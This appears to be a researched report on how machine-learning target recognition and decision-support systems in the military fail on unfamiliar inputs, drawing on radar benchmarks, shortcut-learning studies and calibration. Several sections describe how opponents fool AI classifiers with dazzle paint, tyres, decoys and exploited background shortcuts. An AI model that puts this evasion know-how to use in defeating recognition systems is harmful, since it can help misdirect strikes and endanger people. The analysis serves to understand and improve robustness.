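# The reliability of machine-learning analysis in unfamiliar military situations

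## What machine analysis does in military sensing, and what makes an input unfamiliar

Armed forces collect more imagery, radar data and written reporting than their analysts can examine, and they use machine learning to sort it. The oldest use is automatic target recognition (ATR), software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as "tank" or "truck". Newer systems combine many sources into one picture of the battlefield, summarise reports and propose actions. All these systems use models trained on past examples. The range and frequency of those examples make up the training distribution, and an input outside it is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD). A model's performance on familiar inputs is a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar ones.

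### From the sensor to the decision

Suppose an aircraft carrying synthetic aperture radar (SAR) passes a truck-mounted missile launcher at the edge of a wood. SAR builds an image of the ground from a moving platform, by day or night and through cloud. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous system into four stages: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. The launcher's image goes through the same stages, but a person makes the decision.

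Errors can enter at the sensor. Vibration blurs an image, radio interference corrupts it, and in radar the geometry of the scene can hide part of an object or shift its position in the image. No later stage can restore detail the sensor failed to record, and the software processes a damaged image the same way as a clean one.

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical design, proposed by Lincoln Laboratory in the United States in 1993, for recognising targets in radar images. A pre-screening step quickly scans the whole scene, discards obvious background and keeps small regions that may contain a target. A discrimination step then examines those regions more closely and removes natural clutter. Most researchers now call these two steps together "detection". Finally, a classification step identifies the category, or even the specific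 model, of each remaining object.

The consequences of a detection error depend on whether the system misses a real target or passes a false one. If pre-screening discards the launcher's region, the classifier never receives it, and the launcher is absent from everything later derived from that image. If discrimination lets a rock outcrop through, an ordinary classifier assigns the rock to one of its vehicle classes because it has no others. A classification error, such as labeling the launcher a "fuel truck", is harder to notice than either because the system has found a real object in the right place and only the label is wrong.

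The label then enters a decision-support system, software that gathers information from many sources and presents it to commanders. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), such systems correlate imagery, sensor reports, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly units in a continuously updated store shared by authorised users. A false label therefore reaches many people at once. It can also distort how analysts interpret later evidence. For example, an analyst who receives a radio intercept from a missile unit may look for the unit elsewhere because the map wrongly shows a fuel truck at the unit's location. Two entries derived from the same faulty image can also be mistaken for independent confirmation.

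The system uses the combined picture to generate recommendations. For an officer who directs artillery, it ranks likely threats and suggests which units could best engage them. A classification error changes the ranking, so the mislabelled launcher drops down the list and a fuel truck mislabelled as a launcher rises to the top. It also changes the proposed means of attack, because different targets call for different weapons.

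A person then decides. In the US military's Maven Smart System, the best-known system of this type, human approval triggers the automatic transfer of target information and fire orders to artillery units. Approval is therefore the last chance to catch an error, and an approver who sees a map symbol and a recommendation, without the original image, has little to check them against. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, warns that errors in these systems can lead to misidentified targets even where a human remains formally in control. This can happen through automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Smaller staffs may also contribute. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003, which leaves fewer people who might notice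 a wrong label.

### How a classifier learns, and what its test score measures

Developers train a classifier on pairs: an image, written *x*, and the correct label for it, written *y*. The classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It turns each image into a score for every class, and a second function, the loss, converts the gap between those scores and the correct label into a single number. The training procedure changes the adjustable values slightly in whatever direction reduces the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The quantity that it drives down is the average loss over the *n* training examples:

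(1/*n*) × Σ L(f(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here f is the classifier and L the loss. The user, however, cares about the expected loss over all the inputs that the system will receive in use. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), the average training loss can stand in for this expected loss only when the training examples and the later inputs come from the same distribution. Given enough examples, the two quantities then converge. Without that condition, a low training loss does not guarantee a low loss in use.

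A test score has the same limit. Developers usually hold back part of their data, train the model on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the held-back part. If all the images, including those held back, came from two summer flights over one training range, a score of 97% is a fair estimate of accuracy on a third summer flight over that range, but not on a winter flight somewhere else. Hodge and colleagues call the premise behind such scores the closed-world assumption.

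Testing on held-back images also fails to expose shortcuts. Training rewards any pattern that lowers the loss, whether or not it has to do with the object. Tamang and colleagues give the example of dogs photographed on grass, where a model can come to associate the background with "dog". If every tank in a training set stood on bare earth and every truck on a road, a classifier could tell them apart by the ground alone, and it would pass a test on held-back images with the same coincidence.

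An input can therefore be unfamiliar to a model even though the system's designers intended to cover it. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the intended domain. A rare European sign lies inside it but appears in too few training images. A third sign may appear often enough in the data, but the model has still failed to learn it. More images help with the rare sign, while the third sign requires a change to the model or its training. A vehicle built for Europe should not be driven in China until someone has redefined its domain and repeated the safety work. Similarly, a vehicle type can be listed in a military system's written requirement and still be unfamiliar to the model.

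### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the inputs a model receives in use. Three expressions describe where the difference lies. P(*x*), the distribution of inputs, is how often each kind of image occurs. P(*y*), the distribution of classes, is how often tanks, trucks and launchers occur. P(*y*|*x*), read "the probability of *y* given *x*", is the chance that each label is correct for a particular image.

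Snow over a vehicle park makes images of the tanks differ from those in the training set, though the correct label is still "tank". Researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes while the probability of each label given the input, P(*y*|*x*), does not. A new sensor also causes it. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that has no training data from below-freezing conditions and so will not be accurate in them. It also lists dirt on a sensor and updates to the sensor's software. Gradual changes such as the build-up of dirt are hard for operators to notice, because performance declines slowly and no single event prompts them to check.

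The frequency of a class can change while its appearance stays the same. If an enemy withdraws most of its armour from a sector, the remaining tanks look as they did before, but tanks are now rare, so P(*y*) has changed. This is called prior shift, or label shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives an exact correction that follows from Bayes' theorem. It multiplies the model's old probability for each class by that class's new frequency divided by its old frequency, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

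P_new(*y*|*x*) = [P_old(*y*|*x*) × P_new(*y*) / P_old(*y*)] ÷ [the sum of the same expression over all classes]

The correction works only if the model's old probabilities were accurate and someone knows the new frequencies, which in a war means knowing how many tanks the enemy has left in the sector.

A vehicle type that entered service after the training data were collected is a new class. Hodge and colleagues treat an added class as a label shift, Tamang and colleagues treat it as a semantic shift, and *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) separates it from the standard kinds of shift. A practical argument for separating it is that the classifier's list of labels lacks the right answer, so every label it can give is wrong. The frequency correction cannot help because the new class has no frequency in the training data to divide by.

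Finally, the meaning of a familiar image can change. Suppose an enemy begins to carry rocket launchers under the covers of ordinary civilian trucks. The trucks look exactly as they did a month earlier, so P(*x*) is constant, but the chance that such a truck carries a weapon has risen. This change in P(*y*|*x*) is called concept shift. The images don't show the change, so the armed force using the model has to learn of it from another source, such as an agent's report or an attack.

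In the field, these kinds of unfamiliarity occur together. A winter offensive can bring snow, a new vehicle and a different mix of familiar ones in the same week.

### Rare targets and false alarms

A change in how common targets are can make a detector nearly useless, even if it recognises objects as well as before. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that set off an alarm. Neither depends on how common targets are, because each is measured within a single group. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, does depend on how common targets are, because it counts alarms from both groups.

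Take a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and use it in two places that each contain 100 targets.

| | One object in 10 is a target | One object in 1,000 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Objects examined | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Targets found | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 9 of 900 | 999 of 99,900 |
| Precision | 90 of 99 alarms, or 91% | 90 of 1,089 alarms, or 8% |

Where one object in 10 is a target, an analyst can trust most alarms. Where one in 1,000 is, the analyst must dismiss about eleven false alarms for every correct one. Restoring 91% precision there, at the same recall, would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, roughly a hundredth of the original. Bayes' theorem gives the same result as the table, correcting a probability of 91% learned in the first setting to 8% in the second.

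Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can be high even for a detector that finds no targets. If one object in 1,000 is a target, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. Targets are also usually rare in wide-area surveillance. Zhou and colleagues note that modern high-resolution radar covers large areas in which vehicles or ships occupy a small fraction of the image. Precision measured on a test set in which one object in ten is a target will therefore be higher than precision in actual surveillance.

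Developers can trade precision against recall by moving the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm. A higher threshold removes false alarms but misses some real targets. The National Academies study recommends setting this balance by mission. A system that locates targets for attack may need high precision at the expense of recall, while high recall may suit surveillance better. A detector tuned for one of these missions is badly tuned for the other, even over the same ground.

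### Why military data are scarce and soon out of date

Civilian image recognition developed using collections such as ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs. Radar collections are much smaller. MSTAR, the American vehicle dataset from the mid-1990s that much of the field still uses as a benchmark, has 14,557 images of ten vehicle types, according to a survey by Zhou and colleagues. The largest classification set in the survey, ATRNet-STAR, has 194,324 images of 40 types. One aircraft set has only 144 images. A ship collection with 98 categories has 5,243 images, an average of about 53 per category, but a few common categories account for most of the images.

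Training data are limited partly because of cost. Radar measurements are much more expensive than photographs, and labelling them takes specialists, who still make errors when part of an object is hidden. Simulated images are cheaper, but they differ from measured ones, so training on them creates another mismatch between the training data and real inputs. Images of enemy equipment are hard to obtain even with more money. A developer can drive a friendly tank around a test range in every season and image it from every side, but few developers can do that with an opponent's newest launcher. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published *Beyond Targeting*, adds that data about combat are limited in general, and that deception and uneven sensor placement skew the data that exist.

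The war in Ukraine has eased the shortage of drone video. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence is to use 500,000 hours of footage from the war to train AI-equipped drones. The footage is less varied than its length suggests, because neighbouring frames of video are almost identical. It should help most with the vehicles, terrain and cameras of that war, and is much less useful for a radar classifier or for a force that faces a different army.

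Secrecy keeps existing data apart, for a sound reason. The National Academies study warns that an adversary who merely sees the training and test data can use them to work out how to make a system fail in the field. The study also acknowledges that separating the training data from operational networks protects them but hinders rapid updates from new operational data. Some obstacles to combining data are more mundane. In the two planning processes that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined, ammunition resupply and the scheduling of air missions, much of the needed information was in individual units' spreadsheets and slides.

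Opponents also change their appearance on purpose. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* describes Russian military vehicles painted in vivid patterns that resemble the "dazzle" camouflage of First World War ships, apparently to hide them from Ukrainian drones that use computer vision. In RNL's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin explained that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the images used to train the classifier. He expected any one paint scheme to have a short useful life because developers can retrain the classifier. However, retraining would take thousands of images of painted vehicles, and someone would have to collect them while the paint still works. Russia has also laid tyres on top of parked bombers. In The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing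 Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed that the aim was to confuse incoming weapons that match what they see against an image. Her account establishes the purpose of the tyres but not how often they work.

Unlike paint and tyres, which make a real target look unfamiliar, decoys can mislead a classifier by looking familiar. *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (Defense Express, December 2026) describes dummy launchers that Russian troops had left in plain view near real, much better concealed equipment. A good dummy resembles the launchers in the training set, so a classifier can label it "launcher" in what appears to be a routine detection, and a check for unusual images would not flag it.

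## How target recognition fails when the view, the scene or the vehicle changes

Radar has the longest record of these failures because researchers have tested classifiers on the same ten vehicles for almost thirty years. These vehicles, from the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dataset, are two tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of all studies of radar target recognition still rely on them.

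### The MSTAR test

The standard test varies only the depression angle, which is the angle below the horizontal at which an airborne sensor points at the ground. Developers train a classifier on 3,671 images taken at 17° and test it on 3,203 images taken at 15°. Both sets show each vehicle from almost every direction around it. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, and modern networks are right about 99%.

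Researchers call this setup MSTAR's standard operating condition. Operating conditions are the sensor, target and environment settings under which someone trains, tests or uses a system, and here they hardly differ between training and test. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) point out in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* that both sets contain exactly the same vehicles, in the same configuration, at the same positions on the ground. A score of 99% therefore shows that a network can recognise a particular T-72 on a particular patch of grass after the viewing angle changes by two degrees.

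Researchers knew of this limit when the collection was new. In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) wrote that methods relying on measured examples can handle only the scenarios in their reference database. They favoured physical models that predict how a target would look in other circumstances. Most later work instead learned from the measured examples.

### Shortcut learning

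A classifier that tells tanks from trucks by the ground beneath them has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions.

Their simplest demonstration uses drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Three rules sort these images correctly: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A simple network learned to sort by position. It did well on new drawings with the same arrangement, so its reliance on position became clear only when the shapes moved and its performance fell to random guessing.

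The same thing has happened in medicine, where a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which let it predict pneumonia reasonably well from each hospital's rate of the disease. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets don't remove the problem, because they contain systematic coincidences too.

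In a well-known story, an army's neural network learns to recognise the weather or the time of day instead of tanks. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that this probably never happened. In an email quoted in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Ed Fredkin offered a possible origin for the story, an objection he recalled raising at a talk about a tank-detecting network about half a century earlier. His objection was that the picture with tanks came from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day.

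*Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) notes that in the MSTAR radar dataset, all the images of one vehicle type often share a background. Since each vehicle also stands in the same place in the training and test images, a network can identify many vehicles by their patch of ground. The ground is all flat grassland, but patches reflect radar differently depending on the height, density and water content of their vegetation.

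Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much trained networks use it. They divided each image into the vehicle (V), its radar shadow (S) and the surrounding ground (G). They then applied the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Let v be the network's score for the correct class when the regions in brackets are intact and noise replaces the others. The contribution of the ground is then:

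⅓[v(G) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(G,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(G,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(G,V,S) − v(V,S)]

Each bracket is the gain from restoring the ground to an image that already has one, both or neither (∅) of the other two regions. The weights average these gains over every order in which the three regions could be restored.

Across eight networks, the ground supplied between 27% and 50% of the total contribution, and in four of them it supplied more than the vehicle did. Test accuracy did not indicate how much a network relied on the ground. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, relied on it most, while another network scored only one percentage point lower with about half that reliance.

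Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to brightness. The ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness varied by vehicle type in similar ways in the training and test sets. Randomising that ratio reduced the networks' use of the ground, but the larger networks still used the ground's texture.

### A larger and more varied benchmark

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. A radar on a drone imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to heavy trucks, at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. The vehicles were in five settings: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The published total of 194,324 images includes each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, so about 97,000 are distinct.

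The official tests change one operating condition at a time. Liu and colleagues ran ten classifiers on each test. Guessing would score 2.5%.

| Change between training and test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random division of the images) | 76.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 60.9% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | 49.0% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to steeper angles | 21.8% | 43.1% |
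| Viewing direction, from a 60° arc to the rest of the circle | 14.9% | 29.0% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 12.9% | 33.6% |

The best classifiers still work fairly well when the radar setting changes, but none does when the viewing angle or scene is new. Part of the reason is physical. A radar image records how strongly each point reflects the signal back, and a vehicle's edges and corners reflect strongly only in certain directions. Zhou and colleagues note that even a small change of angle may alter which points dominate the image. In a cluttered scene, buildings can hide a vehicle or cast a radar shadow over it. Trees cause an effect called layover. Radar places echoes by distance, so the echo from a treetop can land on top of a vehicle standing between the tree and the radar.

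In the test of viewing direction, the classifiers were trained on directions from 0° to 60°. The best classifier scored 46.7% on directions from 300° to 360°, but none scored above 27% between 120° and 180°. This is probably because a vehicle's left side roughly mirrors its right, so views from 300° to 360° resemble mirror images of the training views.

### How much of the score comes from the vehicle

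Liu and colleagues suspected that background clutter caused the collapse on new scenes. Shaya (2026) tested this in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* by training ConvNeXt-Small networks on three versions of the images: the whole image, the background with a square around the vehicle blanked out, and the square with everything else blanked out. He tested each network on the version it was trained on, and each result is an average of three runs.

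| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

With the vehicle blanked out, the network still identified the right type in 73.3% of the MSTAR images, using a border of ground only 16 pixels wide. On ATRNet-STAR it identified 63.3%, even though that collection covers five scenes. Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are off-centre, so the position of the blank square might have revealed the type. A further control ruled this out, as a network that received only that position scored 5.2%.

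Shaya trained a separate network on the backgrounds, so these scores show how much information the ground contains about the vehicle type, but not how much a network with access to the whole image relies on it. For MSTAR, the Shapley values of Li and colleagues measure that reliance. For ATRNet-STAR, the evidence comes from networks trained on sandstone and bare soil scenes and then tested on vehicles in the city, the factory and the woodland. Accuracy on whole images fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. Removing most of the background raised it to 30.8%, with gains in all three new settings, which shows that the background had been causing some of the errors.

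ATRNet-STAR's division of its images probably inflates the 63.3% score. The standard test assigns images to training or testing at random and counts the radar's four polarisations of one view as four images. Versions of the same view must often appear in both sets, so a network can get the right answer by recognising a patch of ground from its training set. The 96.8% score has a similar weakness, because its test images come from the same scenes as the training images. The true loss from a change of scene may be somewhat smaller than the drop from 96.8% to 22.8%, but the new-scene score is still very low.

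The background also explains only part of that loss, since removing it recovered just 8 of the 74 percentage points. The "vehicle only" images still included some ground, because the square measured 80 pixels a side and the typical vehicle's box only 45, about a third of the area. Hidden vehicles and layover presumably account for much of the rest, and a network can't recover echoes that a building has blocked. In the official tests, the best result on new scenes, 33.6%, came from a classifier that also learned to separate the vehicle from its surroundings. It scored 27.6% in woodland, where no other classifier using ordinary brightness images passed 7%.

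Shaya then tried SARATR-X, a foundation model, which is a large network that learns general features from a broad collection before being trained for a particular task. SARATR-X had learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in parts that its developers had hidden. It scored almost the same on whole images as the ConvNeXt network, whose earlier training had used ordinary photographs, but was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate when the vehicle was removed. This suggests that training on radar images had not made it concentrate on the vehicle. On new scenes, its accuracy was 16.8% with whole images and 26.1% with the vehicle only.

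Shaya suggests that training a model to fill in hidden patches of radar images teaches it a great deal about terrain, but he did not test this. He also warns against ranking SARATR-X and ConvNeXt on new scenes, because Liu and colleagues found the opposite order from his, with SARATR-X at 19.5% and ConvNeXt at 16.5%. Both studies found that training on more radar images did not solve the problem caused by a change of scene.

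### Changing the viewing angle

More training data usually helps a classifier, so a fair comparison of viewing angles must keep the amount of data fixed. Shaya trained every network on 230 images of each vehicle type and varied only the depression angles of the images. He tried all 14 combinations of one, two or three of the four angles and tested each network at the angles it had not trained on.

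Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Networks trained on a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle. Adding training angles did not help when the total number of training images stayed the same. With the nearest angle 15° away, networks with one, two and three training angles averaged 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3%. Adding a more distant angle could lower accuracy, because it left fewer images from the nearer one. Accuracy at 45° was 71.0% after training at 30° alone and 63.9% after training at 15° and 30°.

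Accuracy varied widely around these averages, so the size of the gap alone gives a planner a rough guide at best. With a gap of 15°, accuracy ranged from 37% to 73%, depending on where the gap lay. Networks transferred between 30° and 45° with over 70% accuracy in both directions, but no network exceeded 42% at 60°.

A comparison of Liu and colleagues' results with Shaya's suggests that more training images from one angle help at nearby angles but do little at distant ones. Liu's team trained a ConvNeXt network on all the images taken at 15°, more than twice as many per vehicle type as Shaya used. It scored 63.2% at 30°, where Shaya's network scored 54.6%. At 60°, Liu's network scored 21.3% and Shaya's 22.4%. The comparison is loose because the training methods and test images differed.

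MSTAR's two-degree difference is far smaller than any of these gaps. ATRNet-STAR has angles only in steps of 15°, so Shaya could not measure how quickly accuracy falls within the first few degrees.

### A library with gaps

An armed force is likely to have images of most vehicles from most angles, with gaps only for the vehicles it has had little chance to photograph. Shaya reproduced these gaps by training networks on images from two angles, but leaving out the second-angle images for ten of the 40 vehicle types. He tested the networks at the second angle and repeated the experiment until every type had been among the ten left out.

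| Training angle of the missing types, and test angle | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on missing types when the other 30 have images there | Accuracy on the other 30 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° and 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° and 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

Adding the missing angle to the library for most vehicle types made the remaining types harder to recognise from that angle. At the widest gap, accuracy on them fell from 22.4% to 9.0%. The network assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 types it had trained on at that angle, which accounts for almost all of its errors. Shaya attributes this to the angle itself becoming a clue to the class. If only certain vehicles appear from 60° in training, an image from 60° points to one of them. Developers create this further shortcut when they improve their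 data for only some vehicles.

This is dangerous in practice because the missing vehicle is most likely to be an opponent's newest launcher. If the experiment's results carry over, the system would tend to mistake a steep view of the launcher for a better-documented vehicle, possibly a friendly one. Operators would have little reason to suspect an error, because the system would be doing well on everything else at that angle. Shaya calls such answers "confident" misidentifications, although he recorded only the labels, not the confidence scores.

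He proposes a simple safeguard. The aircraft's records give the viewing angle, so software can compare it with the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large. This does not require a better network, but it does require skilled analysts. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) notes that only a well-trained and experienced eye can distinguish radar images of such vehicles. The safeguard also does not help with a vehicle that has no library entry.

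All of Shaya's results on angles, libraries and new scenes come from civilian vehicles. Tanks and launchers have different shapes, with turrets, guns and external equipment, so tests on vans and buses can't show how much recognition performance would drop for them. The experiments also used only brightness images, one main network design and limited training sets, and the library experiment covered three pairs of angles. The finding about MSTAR's background is better supported, since Shaya traces it to work by Schumacher and colleagues in 2004 and 2005, and several groups have reproduced it.

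### Changes to the vehicle itself

Military vehicles of the same type do not all look alike. MSTAR includes three variants each of the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, which differ in equipment such as side skirts. Crews also turn turrets, raise guns and attach fuel barrels. Camus and colleagues encountered these differences when they trained classifiers on simulated images, and they warn that a small change in a vehicle's geometry can matter much more in a radar image than in a photograph.

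A larger change occurs when a detector has never trained on military vehicles. Ready-made detectors from civilian research are free and easy to use. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) examined how well they work on military footage. The researchers, from European defence companies and research institutes, used 3,316 frames with 10,683 labelled objects from STORE, a new collection of ordinary video financed by the European Defence Fund. The collection shows people, civilian cars and vans, and military vehicles including the T-72 and the 2S1 howitzer. The footage has never been public, so no ready-made detector can have trained on it.

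They scored the detectors by average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall in one number. A detector draws a box around each object it reports. To judge each box, the evaluation divides the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover together. The lenient version of the score, AP@0.5, counts a detection as correct if the result is at least 0.5. The stricter version averages the scores for ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

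The evaluation then ranks the detections by confidence and averages the precision over different levels of recall. Suppose a video frame shows four vehicles, and a detector's detections, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Its precision is 1 when it finds the first vehicle, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. It never finds the fourth, which counts as 0. In its simplest form, AP is the average of these four numbers, or 69%. The score falls when a detector misses objects and when false alarms rank above correct detections, so an AP of 30% does not mean that the detector found 30% of the objects.

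Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of detector, each as supplied and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised collection. They fine-tuned the detectors on VisDrone, a set of drone images of Chinese towns and cities. The largest version of RT-DETR had the best overall score, 29.3% by the lenient measure.

| RT-DETR, largest version | As supplied | After fine-tuning on civilian drone images |
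|---|---|---|
| Seen from the air (lenient AP) | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seen from the ground (lenient AP) | 29.7% | 21.9% |
| Small objects (strict AP) | 7.7% | 8.1% |
| Medium objects (strict AP) | 25.0% | 19.8% |
| Large objects (strict AP) | 54.9% | 39.7% |

Fine-tuning on drone images improved every type of detector's results on aerial images but worsened them on ground-level images, which made up most of the original training data. Small objects (no more than 32 by 32 pixels) remained the hardest to detect. No detector reached a strict AP of 10% on small objects seen from the air, and most vehicles appear that small in images from reconnaissance drones.

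Some of the low scores are due more to the scoring method than to the detector's failure to find the tank. The correct box around a tank included its gun barrel, which detectors trained on cars often left out. If the barrel makes the correct box a third longer, a perfect box around the rest of the tank scores only 0.75 and fails the strictest thresholds.

More seriously, the study cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from the effects of place and weather, because all the aerial footage came from one site in France and all the ground footage from one in Norway, where some of it was filmed in snow. The researchers also had to merge all vehicles into one class, because the civilian collections contain no tanks. The scores therefore measure only how well vehicles were detected, which is easier than identifying their type.

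Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Their results are good evidence that training on civilian images is not enough, but they did not train any detector on military footage, so the study does not show how much that would help.

### Why deception differs from accidental change

Snow, a new viewing angle or an unfamiliar town can incidentally make a classifier fail, while opponents deliberately use camouflage and decoys to cause errors. They look for inputs that the classifier gets wrong and keep using the ones that work.

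This alters what a test score can promise. Write P(c) for how often a condition c occurs and e(c) for the error rate under it. The average error is then:

Σ P(c) × e(c)

Suppose a classifier meets 20 equally common conditions, makes no errors in 19 of them and always fails in the last. Its average error rate is 5%. An opponent who can create the last condition at will can raise that rate to 100% without any change to the classifier, because the average depends on how often each condition occurs. The relevant measure is therefore the highest error rate, e(c), among the conditions the opponent can bring about, and high average accuracy does not limit how large this can be.

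The average error rate also doesn't measure how serious each error is. Accidental errors affect important and unimportant objects alike, but an opponent will disguise the most important launchers or place decoys where a wasted strike does the most damage. A disguise that works on one vehicle will probably work on every similar vehicle facing the same software, so the software can miss a whole category of targets even if its error rate looked tolerable in testing.

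Shortcuts make it easier for an opponent to find a change that fools a classifier. If the classifier relies partly on incidental features, the opponent may be able to fool it by changing only those, without altering parts the vehicle needs in order to function, such as its hull and gun. Geirhos and colleagues list changes too small for people to see among the things that can completely disrupt a network's predictions. Such results often come from experiments in which researchers edit the image itself. An opponent in the field can normally change only the vehicle and its surroundings, and the change has to keep working despite weather, movement and different viewing angles.

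High test scores don't protect recognition software from an opponent trying to fool it, but practical obstacles limit the harm. The opponent may not know which software it faces or have a copy to experiment on, and it learns slowly if it can't tell which of its vehicles the other side has recognised. A disguise that works against radar may fail against a camera. Developers can also retrain the software once they have examples of a disguise, which is the limit Humphreys saw in dazzle paint. Automatic checks for unfamiliar inputs add another obstacle, although an opponent can search for inputs that both fool the software and pass the checks.

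Developers can retrain the software to handle a deception only after someone notices it, and field records do not reliably reveal deceptions. When a decoy draws a strike, later pictures of the wreckage may reveal the mistake. But when the software misses a disguised launcher, there is no alarm to review, so the most successful disguises are the least likely to appear in the data developers use to correct the system.

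## Why confidence scores stay high when a model is wrong

Shaya recorded only the labels of his networks' wrong answers, but a US Air Force test also yielded a confidence figure. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by the news site Defense One in December 2021, describes the test. The Air Force trained an experimental targeting program on views of one surface-to-surface missile from an angle, then switched to a second sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" while its confidence was 90%. The mismatch worried him more than the low accuracy, and he blamed the training data.

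The public account omits most of the details needed to interpret these numbers, including the number of images and classes and what counted as a right answer. With four equally common classes, guessing would also be right 25% of the time. The 90% may be the average of many confidence scores or a single estimate of overall success. The sensor, the view and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which change caused the errors. HotHardware's later article, *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, changed the weapon to a surface-to-air missile and called the 90% a "confidence interval", which is a range around an estimate. Military Times wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", though Simpson had described a test.

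The case is therefore a good illustration but weak evidence. Better evidence comes from the way classifiers compute confidence, and from larger experiments.

### How a classifier computes its confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest becomes the confidence score. For raw scores *z*₁ to *z*_K, the probability of class *k* is:

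p_k = e^(*z*_k) ÷ [e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + … + e^(*z*_K)]

Suppose an image gets raw scores of 5 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "launcher". The three exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 152.1, so the confidence in "tank" is 148.4/152.1, or 97.6%. If the network's last layer doubled every score, to 10, 2 and 0, the confidence would rise to 99.96%, even though the same image provides no more evidence than before.

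Training encourages this inflation. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct class. If "tank" is correct, doubling the scores cuts the loss from 0.025 to 0.0004. A network that already classifies its training images correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss by enlarging its scores. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) shows the result on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss on them rose because the probabilities it gave became less accurate.

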